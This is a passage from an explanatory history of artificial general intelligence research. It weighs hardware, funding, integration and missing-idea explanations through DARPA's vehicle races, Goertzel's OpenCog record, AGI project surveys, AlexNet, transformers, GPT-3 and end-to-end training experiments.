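DARPA had more success with cars. In its Grand Challenge of March 2004, driverless vehicles competed for $1 million on a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert. None of the 15 finalists got further than nine miles. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a second race with a $2 million prize. In 2007 six teams completed an urban course with traffic.

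Faster computers can't explain much of the improvement between the two desert races, because computing power would have roughly doubled at most. Research on sensors, perception and planning had also been going on for many years. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's winning team, credited machine learning in many of the car's modules and extensive testing of the whole car. The team's software was otherwise fairly conventional in design.

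Driverless cars provide some of the best evidence from the period for the integration explanation. Most of the parts already existed, and performance jumped once teams had made them work together. Test results were also easy to interpret, since a car either stays on the road or doesn't. However, these systems were built only for driving. Nobody has an equally clear test for a general mind, and in 2005 its parts were much less developed than those of a driverless car.

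### Twenty components

Simple arithmetic suggests why integration might be hard in principle. Suppose a task requires 20 components to work, and each of them works 95 per cent of the time. The probability that they all work is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36 per cent.

If each works 99 per cent of the time, the result is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82 per cent.

For a system of 20 components to work 95 per cent of the time, each component must be about 99.74 per cent reliable. Improving one component from 95 to 99 per cent cuts its errors by four-fifths, but raises the reliability of the whole system only from 36 to 37 per cent if the other 19 stay at 95 per cent. Such small gains may make the project look hopeless until most of the components are excellent.

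The calculation assumes that every component is essential, that failures are independent and that nothing corrects a mistake. Real systems can do better. If the same difficult inputs cause all the components to fail together, the whole could work up to 95 per cent of the time. If the system notices each failure and retries once, with the same chance of success, a component's reliability rises from 95 to 99.75 per cent and the whole's from 36 to 95 per cent. RADAR's users provided this kind of error correction.

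The calculation also assumes that components work as well together as they do alone, and this may be too generous. Twenty components have

20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190

possible pairs, more than four times as many as ten components have. If each pair had an independent 1 per cent chance of a harmful interaction, the probability of having none would be only 15 per cent. This sum is too pessimistic for most designs, because engineers do not connect everything to everything else. In an architecture like Soar, 20 components that communicated only through working memory would need 20 connections.

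Components that exchange information through a shared memory can still contradict one another. The expert systems in the Pilot's Associate did, even though Lockheed's engineers had carefully checked that they could communicate.

Components that people tuned separately can also fail when combined. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 95 per cent of words right and a language program understands 95 per cent of correctly transcribed sentences. If errors are independent, the recogniser gets every word of a ten-word sentence right only 60 per cent of the time. If the language program can't handle a wrong word, the pair understands just 57 per cent of such sentences, well below the 90 per cent or so that multiplying the two original figures would suggest.

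A different language program might understand only 90 per cent of perfect sentences but handle most sentences that contain an error. It would look worse in a laboratory that studied only language, but it would make the whole system much better. Researchers who each choose the best component by their own test can therefore end up with a worse system.

Integration is also harder when the components learn. If the recogniser learns and starts making different mistakes, a language program that had adapted to the old ones may get worse. Brachman and his co-authors warn that several learning programs in one system have to keep their shared knowledge consistent, and that ordinary software engineering, which concentrates on interfaces, does not deal with this. Goertzel later went further and argued that the components of a general mind have to help one another with their hardest problems, an idea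 he called "cognitive synergy".

### Building in stages

Moravec had already suggested a way around some of these difficulties in 1976. He accepted that the effort of finding the best arrangement of many components grows exponentially with their number. But engineers can design small assemblies first and then combine them into larger ones. The effort then grows exponentially only with the size of each stage, and in proportion to the number of stages, plus a small amount for overall planning.

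If a system has 20 components and two possible designs for each, finding the best combination means comparing 2²⁰ designs, or about a million. If the components fall into four groups of five, each group has 2⁵ = 32 possible designs, which makes 128 for all four. Keeping two candidates from each group for the final stage adds 2⁴ = 16 combinations, for a total of 144. Moravec conceded that the result would probably be less efficient than the best of the million, but he accepted this because he expected faster computers to make up for the inefficiency.

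His example was evolution, which built cells from proteins and animals from cells, and produced a technological civilisation in about two billion years. Soar's developers also worked in stages, starting with problem solving and later adding memories for facts and experiences and a component for mental images.

This method works only if people can recognise a good assembly before they have the rest of the system. A cell can live by itself, and a simple animal already combines senses, movement and a way of choosing what to do, so natural selection could act on a working whole at every stage. AI researchers usually built one part, such as a vision program or a planner, and tested it alone. In the speech example, testing in isolation would have favoured the wrong language program. Moravec's argument gives good reason to think that integration need not be impossibly difficult, but it supports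 building simple complete agents and improving them more than perfecting the parts first.

### Systems that organise themselves

Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University had earlier promoted a method for building AI systems out of modules, but he came to think that people could not integrate a general mind by hand. In *A New Constructivist AI* (2012) he argued that designers who build a system by hand have to understand how its parts interact, which limits how large and complex it can become. Some abilities also don't fit into a module. Attention, for example, has to affect what happens throughout the system. Thórisson concluded that a general system would have to develop and reorganise its own architecture, starting from many small components.

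Programmers can build a modern operating system, with its tens of millions of lines of code, by hand because they can state exactly what each part should receive and return. Nobody knows how to write such a specification for common sense, so operating systems are a weak objection to Thórisson's argument. Evolution, Moravec's main example, had no designer, so it supports Thórisson at least as well as it supports Moravec.

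The harder problem for Thórisson's view is that a system would need a way to judge whether a change to one small component helps the whole. In 2012 nobody had shown how to do this for a general mind. His version of the integration explanation is therefore close to the missing-idea explanation, with self-organisation as the missing idea. Researchers soon had much more success training large networks as a whole, which is one way for a system to adjust its own parts to one another.

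### Whether specialisation was to blame

If integration was important to artificial general intelligence, academic habits may have slowed progress. A researcher can finish a better vision algorithm in a few years and compare it with others, but a whole system needs a large team, and its failures are hard to trace to one cause. More than 100 people contributed to RADAR, and even preparing the conference test took substantial time and money.

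Brachman and his co-authors believe that the fields of AI grew apart and that scientists usually need an outside incentive, such as a large grant, to work seriously on integration. All three had worked on DARPA programmes, and they praise the agency for providing that incentive. Their experience deserves some weight, but they give no figures on grants, publications or careers. Newell's evidence was also mostly his own impression, and it concerned psychology, whereas in AI he had seen the opposite.

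Many researchers did work on whole systems, as the 84 cognitive architectures show, although most had far less money than CALO. Funders were also partly responsible for specialisation. DARPA moved from whole systems to separate technologies after Shakey and again after the Pilot's Associate.

Specialisation may also have been a reasonable response to failure, since connecting the unreliable vision programs of the 1980s to a planner did not improve them. A good test of its effect would compare the funding and careers of similar researchers who worked on single parts of a mind and on whole systems. Without such a test, academic incentives probably slowed integration somewhat, but there is little reason to think they were the main cause of the delay.

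## From 2012: Goertzel's three reasons and the record of OpenCog

Thórisson's diagnosis was one of several from 2012. That October the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argued in the essay "Creative Blocks" that AGI research had made no progress in sixty years and needed a breakthrough in philosophy. Ben Goertzel replied on 8 October with his three reasons. Goertzel also led OpenCog, a project to build AGI by joining several components. The project had a timetable, so his explanation can be compared with what happened when he acted on it.

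### Deutsch's missing philosophy

Deutsch was sure that AGI was possible. In the abridged essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) put on its website, he started from the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object as closely as anyone likes. The brain is a physical object, so some program could do what it does. But he thought nobody in 2012 was any better at writing this program than Turing would have been.

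Deutsch believed that the ability to create new explanations sets people apart from everything else we know of. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that we arrive at explanations by guessing, criticising our guesses and discarding the bad ones, rather than by extracting them from observations. He concluded that researchers who treat a mind as a machine for turning experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas are trying to build the wrong thing, and that a faster computer will not help them. He compared them to doctors who try to cure infections by balancing the bodily humours.

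He was still fairly hopeful. He argued that because humans can create explanations and apes can't, the information needed for this ability must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He found it plausible that "just a single idea" was missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

This genetic argument is weak. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, which is about 1 per cent of the total but could encode many ideas. A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out a more basic problem in the thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. Suppose intelligence needs A, B, C and D, and chimpanzees have the first three. Then D explains the difference between the species, but a machine needs all four, and nobody had built a machine with the abilities of a chimpanzee.

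### Guessing the year 2000

Deutsch also argued that experience alone can't teach a mind what to expect. For decades every year had begun with 19, yet nobody was surprised when 2000 began with 20, because people knew how the numbering worked.

Some LessWrong readers thought this underestimated what a program can learn from data. A program that has seen only the years 1990 to 1999 has no reason to expect anything but another 19. If it has seen every year from 1900, it can notice that 0 follows 9 and that the next digit then goes up by one. They pointed to Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of prediction from the 1960s, which considers every program that could have produced the data and gives a program of *n* bits the weight

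2⁻ⁿ.

A program that is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much, so short explanations dominate the prediction. The rule for numbering years is short. Several readers complained that Deutsch had attacked induction at length without mentioning this theory.

The theory answers Deutsch in principle, but nobody can build a mind that way. Even at 100 bits, which is very short for a program, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible programs, or about 10³⁰. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. One of Deutsch's defenders in the thread wrote that calling creativity "just search" was like calling dark matter just physics, which is correct but doesn't explain dark matter.

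Deutsch and Goertzel disagreed less than it seemed. Both thought that AI lacked a way to reach good explanations without trying an absurd number of bad ones, but they differed over whether philosophers or engineers would supply it. A trained network might instead learn to guess well without anyone having a theory of how. Deutsch did not seriously consider this possibility, which is the main weakness in his case for doing the philosophy first.

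### Deutsch after ChatGPT

Deutsch kept to his position as AI improved. In a talk that Siskin summarises in *Knowledge Creation and AI*, Deutsch said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argued that people should leave an AGI free to make its own conjectures. After the release of ChatGPT, he debated the psychologist Steven Pinker in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker. He said he would not want to be without ChatGPT but saw "no sign" of AGI.

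He gave Pinker a more definite argument than any in the essay. He said that a creative machine can't be obedient, because nobody knows in advance what knowledge a problem will require. Nobody in 1900 would have named the uranium atom as a source of plentiful electricity in 2000. A machine whose designers had limited it to the topics that looked relevant then could never have invented nuclear power.

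Pinker accepted that a machine might need unlimited knowledge, but asked why it would also need to choose its own goals. Deutsch answered that a creative system has to decide between lines of research, such as steam and solar power, and so needs values that it can change. Pinker's position seems stronger. An engineer at an electricity company can switch from steam to uranium while still pursuing the company's goal. Deutsch's example is a good argument against restricting what a machine may think about, but he did not show that a machine can't be general if it follows instructions.

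Deutsch's view also risked becoming irrefutable, since he could classify any achievement as AI and therefore as irrelevant to AGI. He reduced this risk in a conversation with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to 24 September 2025. Altman asked about a future model, GPT-8, that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. Such a model would refute his doubts, but a model's failure would be little evidence for them, because physicists have been failing at quantum gravity for about a century.

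### Goertzel's three reasons

Goertzel called his reply *The real reasons we don't have AGI yet*. He admired Deutsch's physics but thought Deutsch had stated a bold view of AGI without really arguing for it. He also saw that people who wanted AGI should fund philosophers if Deutsch was right, but teams building large integrated systems, such as his own, if he was right himself.

Goertzel listed weak hardware first and called it the main reason AGI had lagged. But he thought the computers of 2012 might be powerful enough to run an AGI. The problem, in his view, was that weak hardware made experiments take too long.

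These statements are in tension. If existing machines might suffice, it is not clear that AGI needed better hardware than was available in 2012. Weak hardware could still have been the main reason for the delay if it slowed the search for a working design more than anything else did. This is close to the position Moravec had retreated to in 1978, and both imply that ideas were missing too.

His second reason was that general AI received very little money, while companies spent heavily on narrow systems. His examples were IBM's Watson, which had beaten the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Google's self-driving cars. Goertzel expected this to change suddenly after what he called an "AGI Sputnik". The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and within a year the United States had founded both NASA and the agency that became DARPA. He thought an impressive enough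 demonstration of general AI would likewise convince governments and companies that AGI was within reach, and they would race to fund it.

The prediction was reasonable, since Japan had set off a smaller race in 1981 by announcing the Fifth Generation project before it had a machine to show. Goertzel's version was also specific enough that it could be proved wrong. It required a demonstration of fairly general ability to come before the large sums, and the events of the next ten years tested that order.

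His third reason was the difficulty of integrating components into a system whose behaviour depends sensitively on each of them. Evolution had fitted the parts of the brain to one another as closely as the organs of the body, while AI researchers had developed their algorithms in separate communities, on different principles and for different tasks. Goertzel suspected that getting such parts to work closely together was the "secret sauce" of AGI, more than any particular algorithm.

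Goertzel thus named hardware as the main reason AGI had lagged and integration as the main missing ingredient. These claims fit together if slow computers mattered chiefly because they slowed the work of integration. But someone who doesn't know how to make components work together is missing an idea, even if it is an engineering idea and has nothing to do with Popper. Goertzel was therefore closer to Deutsch than he made it sound.

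### How few people worked on AGI

Goertzel gave no count of AGI researchers, but later surveys counted AGI projects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 projects in 37 countries. It also raised the 2017 figure to 70, so most of the increase came from a wider and better search.

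They sorted the 72 projects mainly by the number of full-time staff.

| Size | Approximate full-time staff | Projects in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 or fewer | 30 |
| Small to medium | 5 to 15 | 23 |
| Medium | 15 to 30 | 13 |
| Medium to large | 30 to 50 | 2 |
| Large | 50 or more | 4 |

These ranges allow a rough total. If each small project had one person and the others were at the bottom of their ranges, the 68 projects below the top group employed

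30 × 1 + 23 × 5 + 13 × 15 + 2 × 30 = 400 people.

Adding up the top of every range gives a total of 985. The true figure is probably between the low and high totals, although Fitzgerald and colleagues also considered publications and funding when judging size. Some of the smallest projects were one person's hobby. CALO alone had involved more than 300 researchers, so all these projects together were about one to three times its size.

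The four large projects were DeepMind, OpenAI and two attempts to simulate the brain (Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project). Only nine of the 72 projects had identifiable military links, mostly for basic research, and Fitzgerald and colleagues found no sign of a government pursuing AGI for strategic reasons. They also looked for AGI projects at Amazon, Apple, Intel and four other large companies and found none.

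The count depends on projects' stated aims. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out work on deep learning (the training of large neural networks) unless a project explicitly aimed at AGI, because there was too much of it to survey and it would have dominated the results. They counted a project as active if it had shown any activity in the previous three years. They also found 39 organisations that advertised an interest in AGI but did little or no visible work on it.

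With those reservations, Goertzel was right that general AI was a tiny field, but a larger one would not necessarily have succeeded. By 2020 most of the projects had had several years to produce something striking on a small budget, as Pomerleau did with his road-following network, and few had. DeepMind and OpenAI, which attracted the most attention, were also among the best funded. That fits the funding explanation, but they mainly trained large networks and did not follow Goertzel's kind of design.

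### Voss's version

Peter Voss, who had contributed to the book in which Goertzel popularised the term AGI, gave different reasons eleven years later. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) argued that no project had combined the right theory with enough money. They doubted that hardware was still a major obstacle, because ChatGPT showed that computers could already produce highly sophisticated language.

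This is decent evidence about running a system in 2023 but poor evidence about the delay before then, and it leaves out training, which takes much more computation. Voss and Jovanović also used language models as evidence that the hardware was good enough, while denying that these models were a route to AGI. A different kind of mind might need less computation than ChatGPT or a great deal more.

They were more convincing about incentives. Academics have to publish, companies need impressive demonstrations, and almost everyone wants a better score on an existing test. An early general system would do badly on tests written for specialised ones. Even a well-funded project with a good theory could fall into what they called the "Narrow AI Trap", in which programmers solve a problem themselves and build the solution into the machine. This raises the score without making the machine any better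 at adapting to new problems. Martin Marietta's demonstrations of the Army's vehicle in the 1980s fit this description well.

Voss and Jovanović counted work as effort on AGI only if it was an identified step in a detailed plan for achieving it. By that standard, only a tiny number of the tens of thousands of AI researchers were working on AGI, and research on generative AI did not count. They assumed that AGI would be reached by following a detailed plan. Their standard excludes OpenAI's work on language models, although OpenAI's declared aim was AGI, and so overstates the shortage of effort. Voss also had a rival design to promote through his company, Aigo.ai.

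They wrote that language models fundamentally lacked robust reasoning, a claim that is hard to defend after these models' mathematical results in 2026. Their objection that such models learn almost nothing after training ends has held up better, since GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory.

Voss and Jovanović also criticized older attempts at AGI, complaining that cognitive architectures were far too modular and lacked a deep theory of learning. On this view, it is a mistake to start with separate modules, even if designers later try to join them. Goertzel wanted his components to interact much more closely than those of earlier architectures, but he still started with separate components.

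### Cognitive synergy

OpenCog grew out of Goertzel's earlier commercial systems, Webmind and Novamente, and became an open-source project in the late 2000s. Its central component was the AtomSpace, a shared memory structured as a network. A node might stand for a cup, and a link might record that cups are breakable. Each node or link also had numbers for how likely it was to be true, how much evidence supported it and how much attention the system should currently give it.

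The reasoning component, Probabilistic Logic Networks, drew uncertain conclusions from these items. Suppose that a household robot knows that 90 per cent of the objects on a shelf are cups and that 80 per cent of cups are breakable. It also knows that a tenth of all the objects in the house are cups and that a fifth of all objects are breakable. It first works out how many of the things that are not cups are breakable:

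(0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.13.

The probability that an object from the shelf is breakable is then

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.13 ≈ 0.73.

The calculation assumes that cups on the shelf are no more or less fragile than other cups, and likewise for everything else. A single step like this is easy, but choosing among the enormous number of possible steps is hard, which is Lighthill's combinatorial explosion again.

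Goertzel's answer was cognitive synergy. When one component got stuck, others were supposed to help with the part it couldn't solve. MOSES, a component that learned by evolution, generated small programs, tested them on examples and varied the best ones. It could look for patterns in the robot's experience and suggest promising steps to the reasoner. The reasoner could in turn predict which new programs were worth testing. DeSTIN, a neural network for vision, would add the objects it recognised to the AtomSpace, and knowledge that the robot was in a kitchen would help DeSTIN recognise a half-hidden cup. RelEx turned English sentences into relations between words. If a sentence had two possible meanings, the reasoner could reject the one that made no sense.

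Some invented numbers show why this was attractive. If a chain of reasoning has ten steps and there are 100 options at each, there are

100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ possible chains.

If another component can narrow the options to five at each step, this falls to

5¹⁰ ≈ 10 million.

At a million chains a second, the first search takes about three million years and the second takes ten seconds. No realistic improvement in hardware would produce as large a speedup.

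The benefit depends on how often the helper keeps the right option among its five. If it does so 90 per cent of the time, the right chain survives all ten steps with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, which is useful. If it does so only half the time, the probability is about one in a thousand. A system of mediocre components may therefore gain almost nothing from integration, while one with somewhat better components improves dramatically.

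Goertzel accepted that a partly built system would probably look unimpressive. This makes his theory difficult to test, because a project close to success can look the same from outside as one that will never work. The difficulty of integration could also cause the funding shortage, because a sponsor who can't tell the two kinds of project apart has good reason to fund a narrow system that already does something.

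### The plan and the record

In 2011, OpenCog's timeline set out a series of developmental stages leading to "full-on human level AGI" in 2019 to 2021. The programmer Matt Mahoney recalled the timeline on an AGI mailing list in early 2019 and went through what had become of its parts. Goertzel replied in *The future of AGI* (2019), which quotes Mahoney's message in full.

Progress had been quick at first. The developers made chatbots, connected OpenCog to characters in virtual worlds and did some work with robots. Then, according to Mahoney, nearly every component had problems.

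| Component | Intended role | Record by 2019, according to Mahoney |
|---|---|---|
| AtomSpace | Shared memory for all the others | Scaled poorly across several computers; never integrated |
| MOSES | Learn small programs from examples | Never had hardware that could take it beyond toy problems |
| DeSTIN | Vision | Recognised handwritten digits; never had powerful enough hardware |
| RelEx | Understand English | Brittle, confused by ambiguous sentences and unable to learn well from ordinary text |

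He added that OpenCog had no knowledge base, and that investors and developers had lost interest. By 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues could find no sign that DeSTIN was still active.

Mahoney was a little harsh on MOSES, which researchers had also used to look for patterns in genetic data. But that was a narrow use of one component, much as Strategic Command had taken a few pieces of CALO's programme. OpenCog clearly failed on its own timetable, because by the end of 2021 its developers had reached neither human-level AGI nor an intermediate stage that other researchers recognised as close to it.

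Other components were supposed to make up for several of these weaknesses. The reasoner, for example, was supposed to resolve RelEx's ambiguous sentences, but it needed common-sense knowledge to do that. OpenCog was supposed to acquire much of that knowledge by reading, which required a component that understood ambiguous sentences. Synergy can improve components that already work moderately well, but it helps much less when each component needs the others to work before it can be useful.

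For the same reason, OpenCog's failure does not show that cognitive synergy is a mistake. If the components never worked together through the AtomSpace as planned, the idea was never tested in a full system. The record shows that integration was hard, as Goertzel claimed, and that he badly underestimated how long it would take, even with a detailed design.

### What the participants blamed

Linas Vepstas, one of OpenCog's original developers, compared AGI research to astronomy, where anyone can enjoy the sky with binoculars but important discoveries require an instrument like the Hubble telescope. His comparison combines the hardware and funding explanations, since AGI researchers lacked the necessary hardware because nobody had funded it.

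Mahoney agreed that weak hardware was a problem. He estimated that the brain performs 10²⁵ operations in a lifetime, which comes to about 4 × 10¹⁵ a second over 80 years, or 40 times Moravec's estimate. He noted that Apple, Google, Facebook and Amazon were together worth $3 trillion and could have paid for hundreds of Hubble telescopes. But he thought AGI needed software and knowledge as well as money and hardware, and people could pass on knowledge at only about 150 words a minute.

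Goertzel conceded in February 2019 that OpenCog had attracted less money and progressed more slowly than he had hoped, but he maintained that its architecture was sound. Neural networks, he wrote, had also disappointed their inventors in the 1960s and 1970s and had still looked unpromising when he taught them in the 1990s, but they succeeded once the money and hardware arrived.

The comparison is a fair warning against giving up too early. But it is weak evidence for OpenCog, because supporters of any neglected method could make it, and most neglected methods do not succeed as neural networks did. Neural networks had also done useful work on modest machines long before they became fashionable, including reading handwriting and steering a NavLab vehicle. OpenCog had no comparable result from integration, which was supposed to be its advantage.

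Weak hardware explains slow progress on some components better than on others. In the autumn of 2012, as Goertzel was replying to Deutsch, three researchers in Toronto won a major image-recognition contest with a network they had trained on two ordinary graphics cards. A group of OpenCog's size could have afforded those cards. DeSTIN's developers may have needed more computing power for their method, but a better method for vision was available. The missing-idea explanation accounts for the slow progress on vision better than the other three do.

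Goertzel had a good answer to Mahoney on knowledge. Face-recognition programs had learned from huge numbers of photographs without anyone describing a face to them, and he expected AI to learn from the web in the same way "once NLP [natural language processing] is sufficiently solved". Five days after he wrote this, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had learned from the text of about eight million web pages. Goertzel was right that the knowledge would come from the web, but NLP didn't have to be solved first. Language models learned to handle language by training on web text.

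He ended by saying that Mahoney exaggerated the value of huge amounts of hardware and underrated fundamental improvements in algorithms. In 2012 Goertzel had called weak hardware the main reason for the delay. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been correcting someone who went further than he did. Either way, by 2019 he attributed the absence of AGI less to weak hardware and more to a lack of ideas.

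### Hyperon

Before that exchange, in December 2017, Goertzel and his partners had raised $36 million for a new organisation, SingularityNET, by selling a cryptocurrency. Much of OpenCog's development moved there. The sum was far more than most projects in the surveys could expect, but only about a quarter of what DARPA had spent on CALO's programme, without allowing for inflation. SingularityNET also had to build the online market for AI services that it had promised the cryptocurrency's buyers, so this was not a full test of what money could do for OpenCog.

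Around 2020 the developers decided to rebuild OpenCog from scratch as Hyperon. They designed a new AtomSpace that could be spread across many computers, which addressed one of Mahoney's complaints. They also wrote a new programming language, MeTTa. MeTTa programs are stored in the same memory as facts, so one part of the system can inspect and rewrite another. An early version of Hyperon came out in 2024, the same year SingularityNET announced that it would spend $53 million on computers for AGI research.

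Goertzel insisted in 2019 that the basic architecture of the first OpenCog was sound, and when the developers started again with Hyperon, they kept the shared memory, the probabilistic reasoning and the idea of synergy. But after more than ten years they had to replace the software meant to hold the components together, so at least part of the shortfall came from engineering problems that more money alone would not have fixed.

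Language models also gave Hyperon's developers much stronger components to join than OpenCog's developers had in 2011. A language model could do RelEx's job far better than RelEx had, and it would bring much of the general knowledge that OpenCog had lacked. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel argued in 2023 that improving language models step by step was not a practical route to human-level AGI, but that they could be valuable parts of a larger system.

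Their published results up to the end of 2025 were mostly tools and small demonstrations. In one demonstration, an agent learned to navigate the game Minecraft by forming rules about the effects of its actions and correcting them when they failed. This is a sensible test of learning in an unfamiliar place, but it covers far less than the full range of human tasks. The 2026 debate about whether AGI had arrived was about large language models from companies such as OpenAI, whose designers had trained a single network to do most of the work that Goertzel had divided among his components.

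## 2012 to 2022: large budgets and single trained networks

Training one network to do the whole job first drew wide attention in autumn 2012, when AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. Over the next ten years researchers trained far larger networks, and a few companies began to spend heavily on AGI. The shortages of hardware and funding that Goertzel had described were easing, and the systems that benefited most had few separate components to integrate.

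### Two graphics cards

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. It had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. AlexNet could make five guesses for each test photograph, and all five were wrong 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Training took five to six days on two video-game graphics cards that cost about $500 each.

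The basic design was old. In 1989 Yann LeCun had trained networks of a similar kind to read handwritten digits. The Toronto team made some useful improvements, but the biggest changes since then were in the number of labelled pictures and the computing power. Each card could do at most about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so the training took no more than

2 × 1.6 × 10¹² × 475,000 seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

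At 500 MIPS, Moravec's figure for AI programs in 1998, that much computation could take 95 years. AlexNet is very good evidence for the hardware explanation, because a known method that had achieved modest results on slow computers did far better on fast ones. It fits the funding explanation less well, because the cards cost only about $1,000, although somebody also had to pay people to label the photographs.

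By 2015 Microsoft researchers had cut the contest's error rate to 3.6 per cent using larger networks, with up to 152 layers. To train networks this deep, they needed a new idea, shortcut connections that let signals skip some layers.

### The transformer

Networks for language were harder to speed up. The usual kind was recurrent, reading one word at a time and updating a running summary of the text. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that each summary depends on the one before, so even a computer with thousands of processors has to work through the words in order. The parallel machines of the 1980s had the same difficulty with long chains of reasoning.

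*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which replaced the word-by-word chain of a recurrent network with direct comparisons between words. The transformer calculates how relevant each word in a passage is to every other word, and uses the results to set how much information to take from each. The input includes each word's position, because the comparisons alone would not capture word order. A passage of 1,000 words needs a million comparisons in each layer, and a passage twice as long needs four times as many. But a parallel computer can make these comparisons at the same time, while a recurrent network needs 1,000 successive steps to process 1,000 words. After 3.5 days of training on eight graphics processors, a transformer set a record for a single model in translating English into French, with a small fraction of the computation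 used to train earlier systems.

The transformer was arguably a missing idea. But its main advantage was that it used parallel hardware well, so it would have been much less useful on a PDP-10.

### GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, came close to testing computing power by itself. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), it had the same transformer design as GPT-2 except for a change in the pattern of attention. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, this took

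6 × 175 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁹ ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP,

at least 200,000 times as much as AlexNet. The Toronto team's two cards would have needed about 3,000 years. Cheaper hardware explains little of the increase. If a dollar bought twice as much computing power every two years, it bought 16 times as much in 2020 as in 2012, and the remaining factor of 13,000 or so came from spending more.

GPT-3 could often do a task it hadn't been specifically trained for when given a few examples in its instructions, which GPT-2 mostly could not do. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes eight versions of GPT-3, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, which OpenAI trained on the same number of tokens. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), average accuracy across 42 tests rose with size, and rose faster when the model was given a few examples first. On some tests, the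 largest version beat systems trained specifically for that task.

These results count against the prediction that bigger machines would only produce the same failures sooner. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that workshop participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more text. One participant compared the work to a particle accelerator experiment, because separate teams had to run the computers, develop the algorithms and look for dangerous behaviour. But GPT-3 made up facts and could not remember one conversation in the next. Its success did not show that even more computing power would fix these faults.

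### How training fits the parts together

OpenCog's developers had to decide how its components would exchange information, whereas end-to-end training adjusts the whole system with a single procedure. *Training Deep Architectures Without End-to-End Backpropagation* (2021) describes the usual steps. The computer sends an example through the entire network, measures the error in the final output, and uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how a small change in each parameter would affect that error. It then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the process with the next example.

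Two tiny modules in sequence are enough to show why this fits the parts to one another. The first module multiplies its input *x* by a parameter *a* and passes on the result, *h*. The second multiplies *h* by its own parameter *b* to give the output *y*. If the correct output is *t*, we can measure the error as

E = ½(y − t)², where h = ax and y = bh.

The chain rule gives the effect of each parameter on the error:

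dE/db = (dE/dy) × (dy/db) = (y − t) × h

dE/da = (dE/dy) × (dy/dh) × (dh/da) = (y − t) × b × x

The adjustment to *a* depends on *b*, and the adjustment to *b* depends on *a* through *h*. Suppose that x = 2, a = 0.5, b = 3 and t = 6. The output is 3, below the target of 6, and dE/da is −3 × 3 × 2 = −18. Because this is negative, raising *a* reduces the error, so training raises it. If *b* is −3 instead, the output is −3 and dE/da is −9 × −3 × 2 = 54, so training lowers *a*. The first module and its input are the same in both cases, but training adjusts the module in opposite directions because the second module uses its output differently.

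When a speech recogniser and a language program are trained together, the same calculation adjusts the recogniser to avoid the mistakes that the language program handles worst. Testing the two programs separately does not show researchers which mistakes those are. The chain rule also provides a way to judge whether a change to one small component helps the whole system, which Thórisson's self-organising systems lacked. It works only if the output varies smoothly with the parameters and people can define the error. Defining the error is easy for predicting the next word and much harder for common sense in general. Researchers had trained networks this way since the 1980s.

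### A robot that learned to see and move together

*End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015) reports an experiment that measured the benefit of training vision and control jointly. A robot had to do four tasks, such as putting a block into a shape-sorting toy. In the fully modular version, a vision network estimated the object's position and a separately trained controller used the estimate. In another version, the controller received richer visual information, but its training could not alter the vision network. In the end-to-end version, training adjusted both parts together.

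| Task | Trained end to end | Richer information from fixed vision | Estimated position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | 100% | 88.9% | 55.6% |
| Shape-sorting cube | 96.3% | 70.4% | 0% |
| Toy hammer | 91.1% | 62.2% | 8.9% |
| Bottle cap | 88.9% | 55.6% | Not reported |

The separate vision network located objects to within about a centimetre, but many tasks allowed an error of only a few millimetres. After joint training, the network picked out different points in the picture, with more of them on the objects that mattered to the task. The end-to-end version and the one with fixed vision had the same design, so the difference in their results comes from training. Some of that difference may reflect the vision network's extra practice on pictures of the actual task, and each figure rests on only 18 to 45 trials. This is still stronger evidence for the value of integration than the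 RADAR tests, which did not compare the system with the same parts working separately.

The researchers trained the vision network first, then the controller alone, and only then both together. Without the second step, the large errors of an untrained controller would have erased useful things the vision network had learned.

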